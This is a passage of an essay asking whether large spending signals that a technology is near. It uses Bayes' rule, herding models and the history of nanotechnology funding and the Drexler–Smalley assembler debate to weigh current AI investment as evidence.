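# Does heavy investment signal that a technology is about to arrive? The nanotechnology boom and AI spending

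## What would it mean for spending to predict a technology's arrival?

Many people take the money now going into artificial intelligence (AI) as a sign that the technology is close, reasoning that companies would not otherwise spend so much. The technology they have in mind is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work or change the economy on a comparable scale. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $381 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about double that for 2026. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI means mostly data centres and the chips inside them. A 2026 essay, *The biggest bet in history*, includes a plain version of the inference, that the amount staked shows these companies really believe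 in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks) "soon".

The nanotechnology boom is a test of this reasoning. In the 2000s, governments and companies spent billions of dollars a year on nanotechnology, a field that owed much of its fame to the molecular assembler. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this device, which would build products by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision, but nobody has ever built one. How much this history weakens a forecast based on AI spending depends on which of two arguments the forecaster is making.

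### Spending as an indicator and spending as an input

Spending could predict a technology's arrival as an indicator, because it reflects when informed investors believe the technology will arrive, or as an input, because it buys researchers, equipment or computing that lead to progress. It can be one without being the other. A firm that bet ten billion dollars on the date of AGI would reveal its belief without bringing the date any nearer, and investors who don't understand a technology can still fund a laboratory that succeeds in developing it.

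Spending can predict a technology's arrival only if investors know something about the timing, that knowledge drives how much they spend, and the money is aimed at that technology. Wachter and Wachter formalize this reasoning using revealed preference, the economist's practice of inferring beliefs from choices. Assuming that firms are not destroying value, they calculate that the AI sector's productivity would have to jump by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending. They note that this is the jump managers believe has happened, and that managers can be wrong.

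Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, show how rational investors could be wrong together. In their model, a new technology appears and nobody knows how productive it is. Each entrepreneur has some private information, but they all draw on similar news media and market reports, so their errors partly coincide. Each can also see, imperfectly, how many others are adopting the technology. Suppose the technology is poor but the shared information is far too optimistic, perhaps because promoters have advertised some flattering test results. Many entrepreneurs invest. Because such false alarms are rare, others who notice attribute the high rate of investment to a good technology. They invest too, which gives the next observers more reason for optimism. Near the peak, most entrepreneurs invest regardless of their private information, so the volume of investment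 no longer reflects it. The boom ends when adoption keeps falling short of what a good technology would produce and the most pessimistic investors drop out.

The model broadly reproduces the dot-com boom of the 1990s, so herding could have caused that boom, but this doesn't prove that it did. The model also concerns how productive a technology is, not when it arrives. Its investors reasonably take heavy investment as good news, because in the model it usually is. But an outsider watching total investment cannot tell when it is a false alarm, and learns least from it at the height of the boom.

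Investors can also spend heavily for reasons unrelated to when a technology will arrive. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer modelled risk-averse investors who come to care about their wealth relative to other people's. Such investors may overinvest in a risky technology even when its expected return is negative, because missing a boom would leave them poorer than everyone else. Wachter and Wachter describe races in which the winner takes most of the market. Each firm invests as if it might win, so total investment exceeds what any one consistent set of beliefs would support. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the big firms' investment as an implicit forecast in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, but they too caution that firms may spend for fear of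 falling behind a rival.

The purpose of the spending also matters. The five firms were already spending about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, some of it on warehouses, offices and older cloud services. Even a new data centre full of AI chips can serve customers of existing products as well as train a more capable successor, so building one is consistent both with expecting AGI soon and with expecting steady demand for what AI can already do.

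As an input to progress, spending can help predict a technology's arrival even if investors judge poorly, provided that a given increase in spending buys a roughly predictable gain. When progress depends on an idea nobody has had, doubling the budget may not halve the wait, or shorten it at all. In AI, the candidate for a stable relation between money and progress is the scaling law, a regularity by which each doubling of computing or data brings a consistent fractional improvement in a model's performance. Sarma and colleagues count these laws among the stronger inputs to forecasting, but they add that the link between measured performance and general intelligence is unclear. To estimate a date, a forecaster would need to know how much improvement general intelligence requires as well as how fast performance is improving.

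A crash would also matter for different reasons under the two arguments. If AI investment collapsed, a person who treated spending as an indicator would conclude that investors had lost faith, and might expect the technology later for that reason. A person who treated spending as an input would expect it later because laboratories could afford less computing, even if the collapse had nothing to do with the technology.

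### What counts as arrival

Capability arrival is the date when a technology can first do a specified thing. It matches the first of three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish, when a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. In the second stage, products and workflows adopt the capability, and in the third it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after initial adoption. Software spreads faster, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delays for AI.

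A forecast of a technology's arrival can depend heavily on how the technology is specified. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use for AGI and related terms, from doing most economically valuable work to causing a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2023 survey they cite, the median AI researcher gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and an even chance of the full automation of labour by 2116. The survey predates a great deal of progress, but the 69-year gap shows how far a forecast can shift when only the target changes.

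A boom can also miss its target but succeed on other measures, or the reverse. Investors' returns are the clearest example of such a measure. The companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the 1990s were right about the internet, as *The biggest bet in history* notes, but their investors lost heavily. Goldfarb and Kirsch's study in *Bubbles and Crashes* opens with a similar case, the online toy retailer eToys. In February 2000 the stock market valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although eToys' 1999 revenue was $30 million, as much as Toys "R" Us took in on a single day. Customers could buy toys on the site, but the company shut down in March 2001.

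The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* recounts how assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, failed to appear, while chemists produced quantum dots, tiny crystals now used in television screens, and lipid nanoparticles, the fatty capsules that carry the active ingredient of mRNA vaccines. Someone who had taken the spending as a sign that useful products were coming would have been right, but predicting assemblers from it would have been a mistake.

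### Weighing spending as evidence

How far an observation should move a belief is a question that Bayes' rule answers. The convenient version uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, give the rule as:

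**posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds**

Prior odds are the odds before the observation and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

**likelihood ratio = P(observation | hypothesis true) ÷ P(observation | hypothesis false)**

Orloff and Bloom work through a screening test for a disease that 0.5% of people have. The test comes back positive for 99% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 50. Even with evidence this strong, a randomly chosen person who tests positive has posterior odds of only about 1 to 4 of having the disease, because it is so rare. If the test also came back positive for 99% of healthy people, the ratio would be 1 and a positive result would leave the odds unchanged, because it would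 be equally likely with or without the disease.

Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, then learns that its field is attracting enormous sums. If such spending is twice as likely when the capability is near as when it is distant, the forecast should rise to 33%. If it is ten times as likely, the forecast should rise to 71%. If companies would spend just as much either way, because they expect good ordinary products or fear their competitors, the forecast should stay at 20% however much they spend.

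To say that firms "would not spend this much unless" a capability were near is therefore to claim that the denominator of the ratio is small, meaning that heavy spending is improbable when the capability is far off. Many defences of the inference address the numerator by explaining why a firm that expected AGI would build data centres, which is easy to grant. The dispute is over how often firms, governments and their financiers invest heavily in a field whose central promise is decades away or impossible.

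Spending by several companies also should not automatically be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Orloff and Bloom show that likelihood ratios from several observations can be multiplied together only when the observations are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one observation doesn't help us predict another. Five technology companies that watch each other's announcements and read the same test results do not meet that condition. If each company's spending had a likelihood ratio of 2 and the companies had judged separately, the combined ratio would be 32. If four of them were copying the first, it would still be about 2.

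### The two meanings of nanotechnology

A nanometre is one-billionth of a metre. According to *Just How Small Is "Nano"?*, from the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick, a strand of human DNA is 2.5 nanometres across, and a gold atom about a third of a nanometre. The NNI, a US programme funded since 2001, coordinates federal agencies' spending on nanoscale research.

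Matter behaves differently at the nanoscale for two main reasons, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *What Is So Special about "Nano"?* The first is surface area. A cube one centimetre on a side has 6 square centimetres of surface. Cutting it into one-millimetre cubes raises the total to 60 square centimetres, and cutting it into one-nanometre cubes raises it to 6,000 square metres, more than a football field. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so the same quantity of material can react much faster, which lets car makers use less precious metal in catalytic converters. The second reason is quantum mechanics, which makes some properties depend on a particle's size. Gold nanoparticles, for example, look red or purple depending on their size. A quantum dot is a crystal so small that its electrons are confined to particular energy levels. These levels shift with the crystal's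 diameter, so a manufacturer can choose the dot's colour by choosing its size.

None of this requires a machine that places molecules one at a time, but the word "nanotechnology" has been used for both, which causes confusion. Drexler (2003) traced the word's history in *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, a paper for a working group of Britain's Royal Society. A Japanese author used it in the early 1970s for work such as precision glass polishing. In 1986 Drexler used it for tiny machines that build products with atomic precision, an idea he credited to the physicist Richard Feynman, and the word became famous in that sense. Over the next decade and a half, researchers applied it to many kinds of work with small parts and particles, including fine powders, thin fibres and the patterning of computer chips.

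The broad sense of nanotechnology is now the official one. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* defines it as the understanding and control of matter between approximately 1 and 100 nanometres, where unusual properties make new applications possible. Drexler accepted that the research community had settled on this usage, and he had been calling his original goal "molecular manufacturing" since the early 1990s. He defined its core as large-scale mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which a machine, rather than random thermal motion, brings the reacting molecules together. Drexler was not a neutral source, since the dispute was over his own idea, but his account of the broad usage agrees with the NNI's definition, which doesn't mention molecular machines that build things.

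Nanotechnology arrived long ago by the broad definition, which Drexler himself remarked that recent computer chips met, but it has not arrived in his original sense. Spending figures are ambiguous in the same way, since a budget labelled "nanotechnology" could pay for better catalysts without funding any work on an assembler.

### One boom as a test

Nanotechnology is a good test of whether heavy spending predicts a technology's arrival because its famous promise was specific enough to check, and a quarter of a century has passed since heavy investment began. The field also produced useful products, so we can distinguish the arrival of the promised technology from commercial success. Its best-known capability did not arrive, so in Bayes' rule the boom bears on the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of heavy spending when a technology is not about to arrive.

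The lesson of the nanotechnology boom depends on what investors funded. If they funded molecular assemblers and were disappointed, the boom is direct evidence against trusting investors' sense of timing. If they funded catalysts and coatings, the boom mainly shows that total spending under a broad label shouldn't be read as a bet on the label's most exciting meaning. It would then not test the judgement of investors who do aim at a capability like assemblers.

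A single failed promise shows that heavy spending can happen without the technology arriving, but not how often. Goldfarb and Kirsch, who study the causes of speculative bubbles, illustrate the problem with racehorses. Most Triple Crown winners might have eaten more oats than vegetables, but the horses that finished last may have done the same, so a researcher has to look at the losers too. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore examined 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, including ones that set off no bubble. A likelihood ratio for spending would need a similar comparison between how often heavy investment preceded technologies that arrived on time and how often it went to technologies that did not. Their sample can't provide this comparison because it includes only innovations that became important, which leaves out machines that nobody managed to build.

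In the United States, the nanotechnology boom also centred on a public programme, whereas companies are paying for most of the AI build-out. A government may fund research to train scientists, support industry or keep up with other countries, even if it doesn't believe that a molecular assembler is ten years away.

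## Who paid for the nanotechnology boom, and how much?

Governments paid for most of the early nanotechnology boom, and companies caught up over the following decade. Venture capitalists and stock-market investors attracted much of the press coverage but supplied a small share of the money. By the most widely quoted estimates, worldwide spending reached $9.6 billion in 2005 and $18.5 billion in 2012, though the totals depend heavily on what the estimator counts as nanotechnology.

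### How the boom began

Drexler introduced assemblers to general readers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. By then physicists were learning to see and move single atoms. IBM researchers had developed the scanning tunnelling microscope in the early 1980s. It holds a fine needle so close to a surface that electrons jump the gap, and the strength of the current shows the height of the atoms below. In 1989, IBM researchers used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials.

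Staff from several US agencies began meeting in 1996 to compare their nanoscale research, and two years later they became an official working group. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Lane and Kalil, 2005) is an insiders' account of how this became a presidential programme. Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil, a White House economic official, told the science agencies that they would fight for requests for more nanoscale money than the White House budget office had advised. They also worked with researchers on "grand challenges" that the public could easily grasp, such as storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube.

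Supporters of the programme argued that nanotechnology might matter as much as the steam engine or the transistor. They also made arguments that would have applied to many fields. Federal funding for physics, chemistry and engineering had fallen behind funding for biomedical research, and a popular new initiative could help restore the balance. About two-thirds of the money would go to universities, where it would help pay for training students. A 1998 evaluation had also concluded that no country had yet secured world leadership in the field.

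Clinton announced the initiative at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on 21 January 2000. Physics Today reported that he was already due in Los Angeles for Democratic fund-raising events, and that his chief of staff urged him to set aside an hour for a science speech at a nearby university. In *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, Clinton (2000) put the initiative at $500 million. He asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight, the sugar-cube library, and the detection of tumours only a few cells across, none of which was an assembler. He said the government had to pay because some of the goals would take 20 or more years. A former White House official told Semiconductor Digest that Clinton's speechwriters later tried to cut nanotechnology from the State of the Union address to save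 time, but Clinton kept it in.

### The money by source

Most worldwide figures come from Lux Research, a New York consultancy that sold analysis of the field. Lux was spun off from a venture capital firm that owned part of a nanotechnology company (CNN/Money, 2004), so it had a commercial interest in the field's growth, but US government reviewers also relied on its figures.

United Press International's *Nano World* column (2006) reported Lux's figures for 2005. Governments spent $4.6 billion on nanotechnology, companies spent $4.5 billion, and venture capitalists spent $497 million, about 2% of all venture investment. Governments in North America and Asia spent $1.7 billion each, and those in Western Europe spent $1.1 billion. Corporate spending had risen 18% in a year, but government spending had risen only 3%. Matthew Nordan of Lux attributed the slowdown to governments finishing their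 new research buildings and moving on to running them.

Lux Research's *The Nanotechnology Report 2004 Features New Investment Strategies, Patent Licensing Opportunities* (2004) forecast that governments would outspend companies for the last time that year. Lux later concluded that companies overtook governments in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The forecast was about five years off, even though it concerned only who would spend more. The briefing also gives Lux's estimate that public and private spending on nanotechnology totaled $18.5 billion in 2012.

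The best before-and-after comparison for US companies comes from Senate testimony. In *Change Required for the National Nanotechnology Initiative as Commercialization Eclipses Discovery*, Nordan (2008) put US companies' spending on nanotechnology research at $2.4 billion in 2007, up 22% from 2006 and 557% from 2000, the year before the NNI began. Those percentages imply spending of about $2 billion in 2006 and $365 million in 2000. Venture investment in US nanotechnology start-ups more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, to $632 million.

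Nordan credited the NNI with much of this growth, arguing that it focused companies' attention and reassured venture capitalists. That is plausible, but he had no comparison group to show what companies would have spent without the programme. Some of the increase may also have come from companies relabelling existing research as nanotechnology once the term became fashionable.

Annual NNI funding grew from $464 million in 2001 to $1.9 billion in 2010, then shrank to about $1.5 billion in 2015. By 2024 it had reached $2.25 billion, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). That is more than in 2010 in cash terms but less after inflation, because US consumer prices rose more than 40% in between. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* describes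 the 2025 request of $2.2 billion as an all-time record. The request for 2026 was $1.45 billion, about a third less than the estimated funding for 2025. Proposed cuts at the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation account for most of the drop, while the request for the Department of War increased.

| Year | Who paid | Requested | Spent or provided | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
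| 2001 | NNI | $497 million | $464 million | The White House; Congressional Research Service |
| 2005 | Governments worldwide | – | $4.6 billion (estimate) | UPI |
| 2005 | Companies worldwide | – | $4.5 billion (estimate) | UPI |
| 2005 | Venture capitalists worldwide | – | $0.5 billion (estimate) | UPI |
| 2007 | US companies | – | $2.4 billion (estimate) | Nordan |
| 2010 | NNI | – | $1.9 billion | Congressional Research Service |
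| 2012 | All sources worldwide | – | $18.5 billion (estimate) | Congressional Research Service |
| 2024 | NNI | – | $2.25 billion | National Science and Technology Council |
| 2025 | NNI | $2.2 billion | $2.12 billion (estimate) | National Nanotechnology Initiative; National Science and Technology Council |
| 2026 | NNI | $1.45 billion | – | National Science and Technology Council |

### What the totals measure

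The NNI's budget is the sum of what each agency counts as nanotechnology research within its own funding from Congress; there is no central fund. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) puts existing spending on nanotechnology research at $270 million, so $227 million of Clinton's $497 million was new money.

Lane and Kalil acknowledged that the agencies had to decide which research counted as nanotechnology. Much of chemistry and physics deals with things a few nanometres across. Rather than pay for all of it, the officials meant the NNI to concentrate on properties that appear only at small sizes and on the ability to control matter at that scale. A small change in what an agency counts can change its total even if its research stays the same. NASA's recent figures, for example, include work by its science directorate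 that the agency had not reported before. Estimates differ even for 2001, when Lane and Kalil say Congress provided $422 million, $42 million less than the Congressional Research Service's figure.

Official reports put the NNI's cumulative total since 2001 at nearly $47 billion. That includes the $1.45 billion request for 2026, which is not spending, and it also seems to include a large amount of emergency spending. The Congressional Research Service counted $20.9 billion up to 2015, and the figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to $5.8 billion. That leaves about $20 billion for 2016 to 2023, or $2.5 billion a year, which is more than the record request. This is probably because the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, a US agency that prepares for medical emergencies, spent almost $5 billion in supplemental money between 2020 and 2022. The National Science and Technology Council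 leaves this money off its graph of annual funding. Without it, the average would be about $1.9 billion a year.

Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. The National Nanotechnology Advisory Panel, or NNAP, reviewed the programme for the US president in 2005 and found that governments counted different things. Some included biotechnology or microscopic machines that the US definition left out. American totals included part of researchers' salaries, which many other countries paid from separate accounts. The panel declined to adjust the figures and looked only for trends common to all the data sets. Public spending had risen sharply since 2000 in every one.

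Private spending is even harder to measure, because companies often keep it secret. Lux estimated venture capital investment in 2002 at $386 million, nearly 50% more than the $261.7 million that a rival consultancy, Cientifica, reported. The Cientifica figure appears in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), whose committee complained of the "generally poor quality" of the data available to it. In mid-2004 Lux expected about $200 million of venture investment that year, but it later estimated nearly twice that. Investment rose substantially after 2000, but nobody knows the amount to within a few hundred million dollars, and the error in the corporate totals could be larger.

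### Old research under a new name

When a field becomes fashionable, researchers and companies have a reason to describe their existing work in its terms. For *Hedging Your Bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms between 2004 and 2006, and checked whether each firm's products and technology worked at scales between 1 and 100 nanometres. At 20 of the firms, they did not. Among executives at those 20 firms, 25% still presented their company as a nanotechnology firm, and another 46% used the label with some audiences and avoided it with others.

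Some executives spoke openly about why companies used the "nano" label. One founder used her company's full name, which included "Nano", when she wanted publicity, and its initials when she didn't. An executive who avoided the label himself thought that "investors will invest in everything that has the word 'nano' in it". The head of an older materials company said it had made the same kinds of products for 50 years and began calling them nanotechnology only when the word caught on. The label was accurate, but to an outsider adding up companies' research budgets, the firm's spending would have looked like new investment in a new field.

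At firms that did have nanotechnology, 54% of executives hedged about the label or distanced themselves from it, often because they thought it suggested a company without products. Overall, Granqvist and her colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between what a firm could do and how its executives used the label.

The firms in the study already had some connection with nanotechnology, and two-thirds were chosen by referral, so these percentages do not describe companies in general. The study also counted executives rather than dollars, and most of the firms were start-ups, whereas large corporations probably did most of the spending. An earlier, larger count by Woolley found that only 298 of the 1,682 companies listed in five nanotechnology directories had nanotechnology capabilities. This is good evidence against measuring the boom by counting companies, but it doesn't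 show what fraction of the $4.5 billion in corporate spending was relabelled.

The definition of nanotechnology widened partly because its early promoters wanted it to. Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, followed five communities in the field from the early 1980s to 2005 and found that futurists and government officials at first welcomed a broad definition, which brought in money and prestige. The money then attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service firms, some of whom stretched the definition further. When these newcomers threatened the early promoters' identity and access to funds, the early promoters tried to narrow the field again.

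### What each kind of investor was betting on

Governments were mostly spending to support science in general and to avoid falling behind other countries. Lane and Kalil argued that the research needed public money because it was too long-term for companies, so the NNI's budget was, if anything, a sign that officials thought the largest benefits were far away. Other countries set up their own programmes after the American one. The United States, Europe and Japan were spending similar amounts, which suggested to the NNAP that they were competing.

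Large companies were investing in better versions of things they already sold. Nordan's examples include car coatings, a reformulated cholesterol drug and batteries for power tools. He told the Senate that nanotechnology was a set of techniques useful to many industries and "not a new industry or market". His firm forecast trillions of dollars in sales by counting ordinary goods that contained some nanotechnology. A company could expect to profit from such products even if no one ever built an assembler.

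Venture capitalists made the grandest claims for nanotechnology but, as a group, put only about one dollar in fifty into it. In the mid-2000s, Steve Jurvetson of the firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson predicted that historians would rank the coming era with the Industrial Revolution, according to Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing?* Venture firms needed start-ups that could go public or find a buyer within a few years, and by early 2006 only 9% of the 143 nanotechnology start-ups they had backed had done either, according to Science|Business' *Venture capital investment in nanotech rises* (2006). Lux called these start-ups unusually risky partly because they depended on scientific advances that don't follow a timeline. Nordan also described a "herd mentality" among venture investors, who were waiting for someone else to succeed before committing more.

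Shares in companies with "nano" in their names rose after President Bush signed a law authorising further nanotechnology research in December 2003, and some of those companies had nothing to do with the field, the researcher David Berube told UPI's *Nano World* (2004). The venture capitalist Josh Wolfe singled out NanoPierce Technologies, which had traded under two other names and which he said did no nanotechnology. Several of these stocks jumped together again one day in early 2004, when the only news about them that Semiconductor Digest's *News Analysis* (2004) could find was a press release recommending two of them.

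That April the investment bank Merrill Lynch launched an index of nanotechnology shares, choosing companies that it expected to earn a significant part of their future profits from the field. It had to drop some that turned out not to be nanotechnology companies. Every share in the index rose when Merrill announced it, but prices were down by a quarter six months later, according to *Future of Technology*, a book from The Economist. The underlying problem was that few listed companies depended on nanotechnology for their revenue, as Semiconductor Digest's *Nano indexes fail as benchmarks but excel as marketing tools* explains.

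Nanosys, a California company founded in 2001, was supposed to give investors a more direct way to invest in nanotechnology. BioCentury's *Nanosys pulls IPO* (2004) reported that it filed in the same month to sell up to $115 million of shares, with Merrill Lynch among the banks handling the sale. Nanosys had patents but no products, and had lost $25.8 million since its founding, according to Maestri's *Nanosys withdraws IPO*. On 4 August it withdrew the offering, blaming market volatility. Shares in Harris & Harris, a listed venture firm that owned part of Nanosys, fell more than 9% that day and another 9% the next morning.

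The withdrawal is weak evidence that investors had lost confidence in nanotechnology. The technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen nearly 10% since the start of July, and several companies in other industries postponed their offerings or cut their prices the same week. CNN/Money's columnist saw the withdrawal as a sign that investors had learned from the dot-com crash. Nordan thought that only nanotechnology companies with actual products could now succeed on Wall Street.

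Rising share prices also did little to pay for research. A company receives money from share purchases only when it issues new shares, as Harris & Harris did when it sold 2.3 million at $8 each, and not when investors trade existing ones. Semiconductor Digest reported that many buyers in 2004 were individuals making short-term trades in very small stocks. They could make money if other people became excited about nanotechnology soon after they did, almost regardless of when the technology would arrive.

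## Could the molecular assembler that inspired the boom be built?

Nobody has worked out how to build a molecular assembler, though nobody has shown that one would violate a law of physics. In the most famous attack on the idea, the chemist Richard Smalley partly misread Drexler's design. He also raised a harder question, about how many chemical reactions such a machine could control. Only experiments could answer it, and researchers had done very few by 2006.

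Billions of dollars went into nanotechnology when molecular assemblers were not about to arrive. This counts equally against treating spending as an indicator whether assemblers are impossible or only distant. The distinction matters when asking whether spending can speed up a technology, because funding the right work might have brought a feasible assembler sooner but could not have produced an impossible one.

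### How an assembler would work

Chemists normally control a reaction by choosing ingredients, temperatures and catalysts that favour the outcome they want. Mechanosynthesis would instead control it by moving the molecules into place. Drexler (1991) developed the idea in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which became the 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

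The assembler would work like an arm on an assembly line. It would pick up a reactive molecule with a tool, hold it at a chosen spot on the workpiece until a bond formed, then let go and return for another.

*Is the Revolution Real?*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes one such reaction. The computing researcher Ralph Merkle and a colleague worked it out with standard quantum chemistry. A tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond and brings it to a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, where it bonds to the pair without an energy barrier. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one part of the double bond, and pulls away, which breaks the other and leaves the carbon atom on the diamond. The reaction had only been calculated, and nobody could yet build the tool.

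A single arm would be too slow to make anything large. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Chris Phoenix (2003) calculated that a device adding a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of material. Phoenix, who worked for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that took assemblers seriously as a coming technology, proposed a factory about a metre wide containing enormous numbers of small devices. Each would build a block its own size, 200 nanometres across, from about 1.4 billion atoms. Progressively larger machinery would then join the blocks in groups of eight, doubling their width each time, to deliver a product 10.5 centimetres across after 19 rounds.

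Phoenix estimated that the factory would weigh about 9 kilograms, give off about 200 kilowatts of heat and make 4 kilograms of product every three hours, so it could copy itself within about half a day. Starting from one small working device, repeated doubling could produce a full-sized factory in about 40 days if every design worked the first time. But he called the three-hour cycle "plausible, though not defensible", and he assumed that the small device, which involves most of the unsolved chemistry, already existed.

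Drexler expected such factories to be extremely productive because smaller arms complete movements more often. An arm one metre long that moves at one metre per second completes about one movement each second. An arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, completes about a million each second. If each movement handles parts with a mass proportional to the arm's mass, a kilogram of tiny arms processes a million times as much material per second as a kilogram of large ones.

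The mechanics are sound, but the argument is based on the number of movements rather than the number of successful reactions. It also gives less reason to expect high output from a device that adds one atom at a time, because an atom is tiny even compared with the device. Each of Phoenix's devices would place about 130,000 atoms per second and still need three hours to make a block its own size.

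### Smalley's fingers

Smalley, a professor at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. He was also a leading campaigner for a national nanotechnology programme. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had drawn him into the field, but he came to believe that frightening stories about self-replicating machines threatened public support for it.

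Smalley set out his scientific objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across, where each atom affects the bonds of the others. To insert one atom correctly, a machine would have to control all of its neighbours too, with a finger for each. But fingers are made of atoms themselves, so they would not all fit. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which an atom would cling to the finger holding it, so the machine often could not release it in the right place. He concluded that neither problem could be avoided and that self-replicating mechanical robots of this kind were impossible.

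Smalley had been less categorical four years earlier, when he thought the finger problems limited the choice of tool but did not rule out the machine. He described both problems when Pescovitz interviewed him for the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He said that 10 or 20 nearby atoms might take part in a reaction, each free to move in three directions, so a machine might have to control 60 motions at once. A bare finger couldn't do that, but with a catalyst or an enzyme at the fingertip, he said, "I think you can do it." An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular reaction by holding the molecules in a suitable arrangement.

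Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that no one had proposed such fingers. His machine would position reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to one another. Enzymes work without fingers, as do ribosomes, the structures in living cells that assemble proteins.

This was a good answer to the fat fingers problem, and even some critics of Drexler accepted it. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with microscope tips, doubted that molecular manufacturing could work with most materials. He still concluded that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis, as IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports.

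Drexler's answer deals less completely with stickiness, because any tool must grip its molecule strongly enough to carry it but weakly enough to release it to the workpiece. In theory, Merkle's twisting tool does this for one reaction. A factory would need a reliable way to do it for every reaction it used.

### Does the chemistry need water?

Chemical & Engineering News, a magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed Drexler's letter, Smalley's response and a further letter from each man in a December 2003 cover story, *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003).

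Smalley apologised for any misrepresentation and welcomed Drexler's apparent agreement that fingers would never work. He argued that the same objection applied to fingers placing larger building blocks, since each block has several atoms to control. On Drexler's comparison with enzymes, he asked where the assembler would get them if it used real ones, and how it would detect a damaged enzyme or correct a mistake. He added that enzymes work in water, so they cannot make anything unstable in water, and that living things have never produced a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He asked Drexler to describe any enzyme-like chemistry he had in mind that worked without water, an area that Smalley said had "eluded us for centuries".

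Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. Conveyors and positioning devices would do the work that water and thermal motion do in a cell. He argued that holding molecules in position should be enough to control a reaction. A machine can keep two molecules in the best alignment while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, making a reaction more likely, and can keep them away from anything else they might react with. For well-chosen molecules, he argued, the standard theory of reaction rates implied that a device could perform millions of operations per second about as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

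Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond from solutions and hot vapours, without enzymes. Drexler expected that the first machines would work in liquid and that engineers would use them to build drier, more precise ones.

In his closing letter, Smalley accused Drexler of retreating into a "mechanical world". He wrote that a robot arm can push two molecules together along only a few directions, but the outcome depends on the path that all of the nearby atoms take. The molecules will usually react, he argued, but not in the way the engineer wants. Drexler had said that an engineer who got the wrong product could change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley doubted that this would leave more than "a very, very short list" of reactions. He insisted that precise chemistry needed something like an enzyme, that an enzyme needed a liquid, and that a machine working in water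 could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology".

Smalley's claim about water was wrong as he stated it. The Foresight Institute replied that researchers had reported in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and that some act on vapours without any liquid. But an enzyme in a dry solvent still carries out its own kind of reaction, so its activity there doesn't show that any tool could build diamond or steel.

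The dispute over reaction paths was the more important one, and the letters did not settle it. Drexler's factory doesn't need to control every atom if the forces between atoms guide the reaction to the right product, which happens for some pairs of molecules but not others. The factory needs enough such reactions to build all of its own parts, including the tools, and to prepare fresh tools after each use. Drexler had calculations for a few reactions, but calculations could not show that the whole set would work, and Smalley had no proof that only a few reactions would.

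Smalley's description of the machine also had some basis in Drexler's own writing. *Engines of Creation* had warned about replicating assemblers, and Drexler's factories came later. Smalley was criticising the version the public knew, while Drexler was defending the version in *Nanosystems*.

### Who won the argument?

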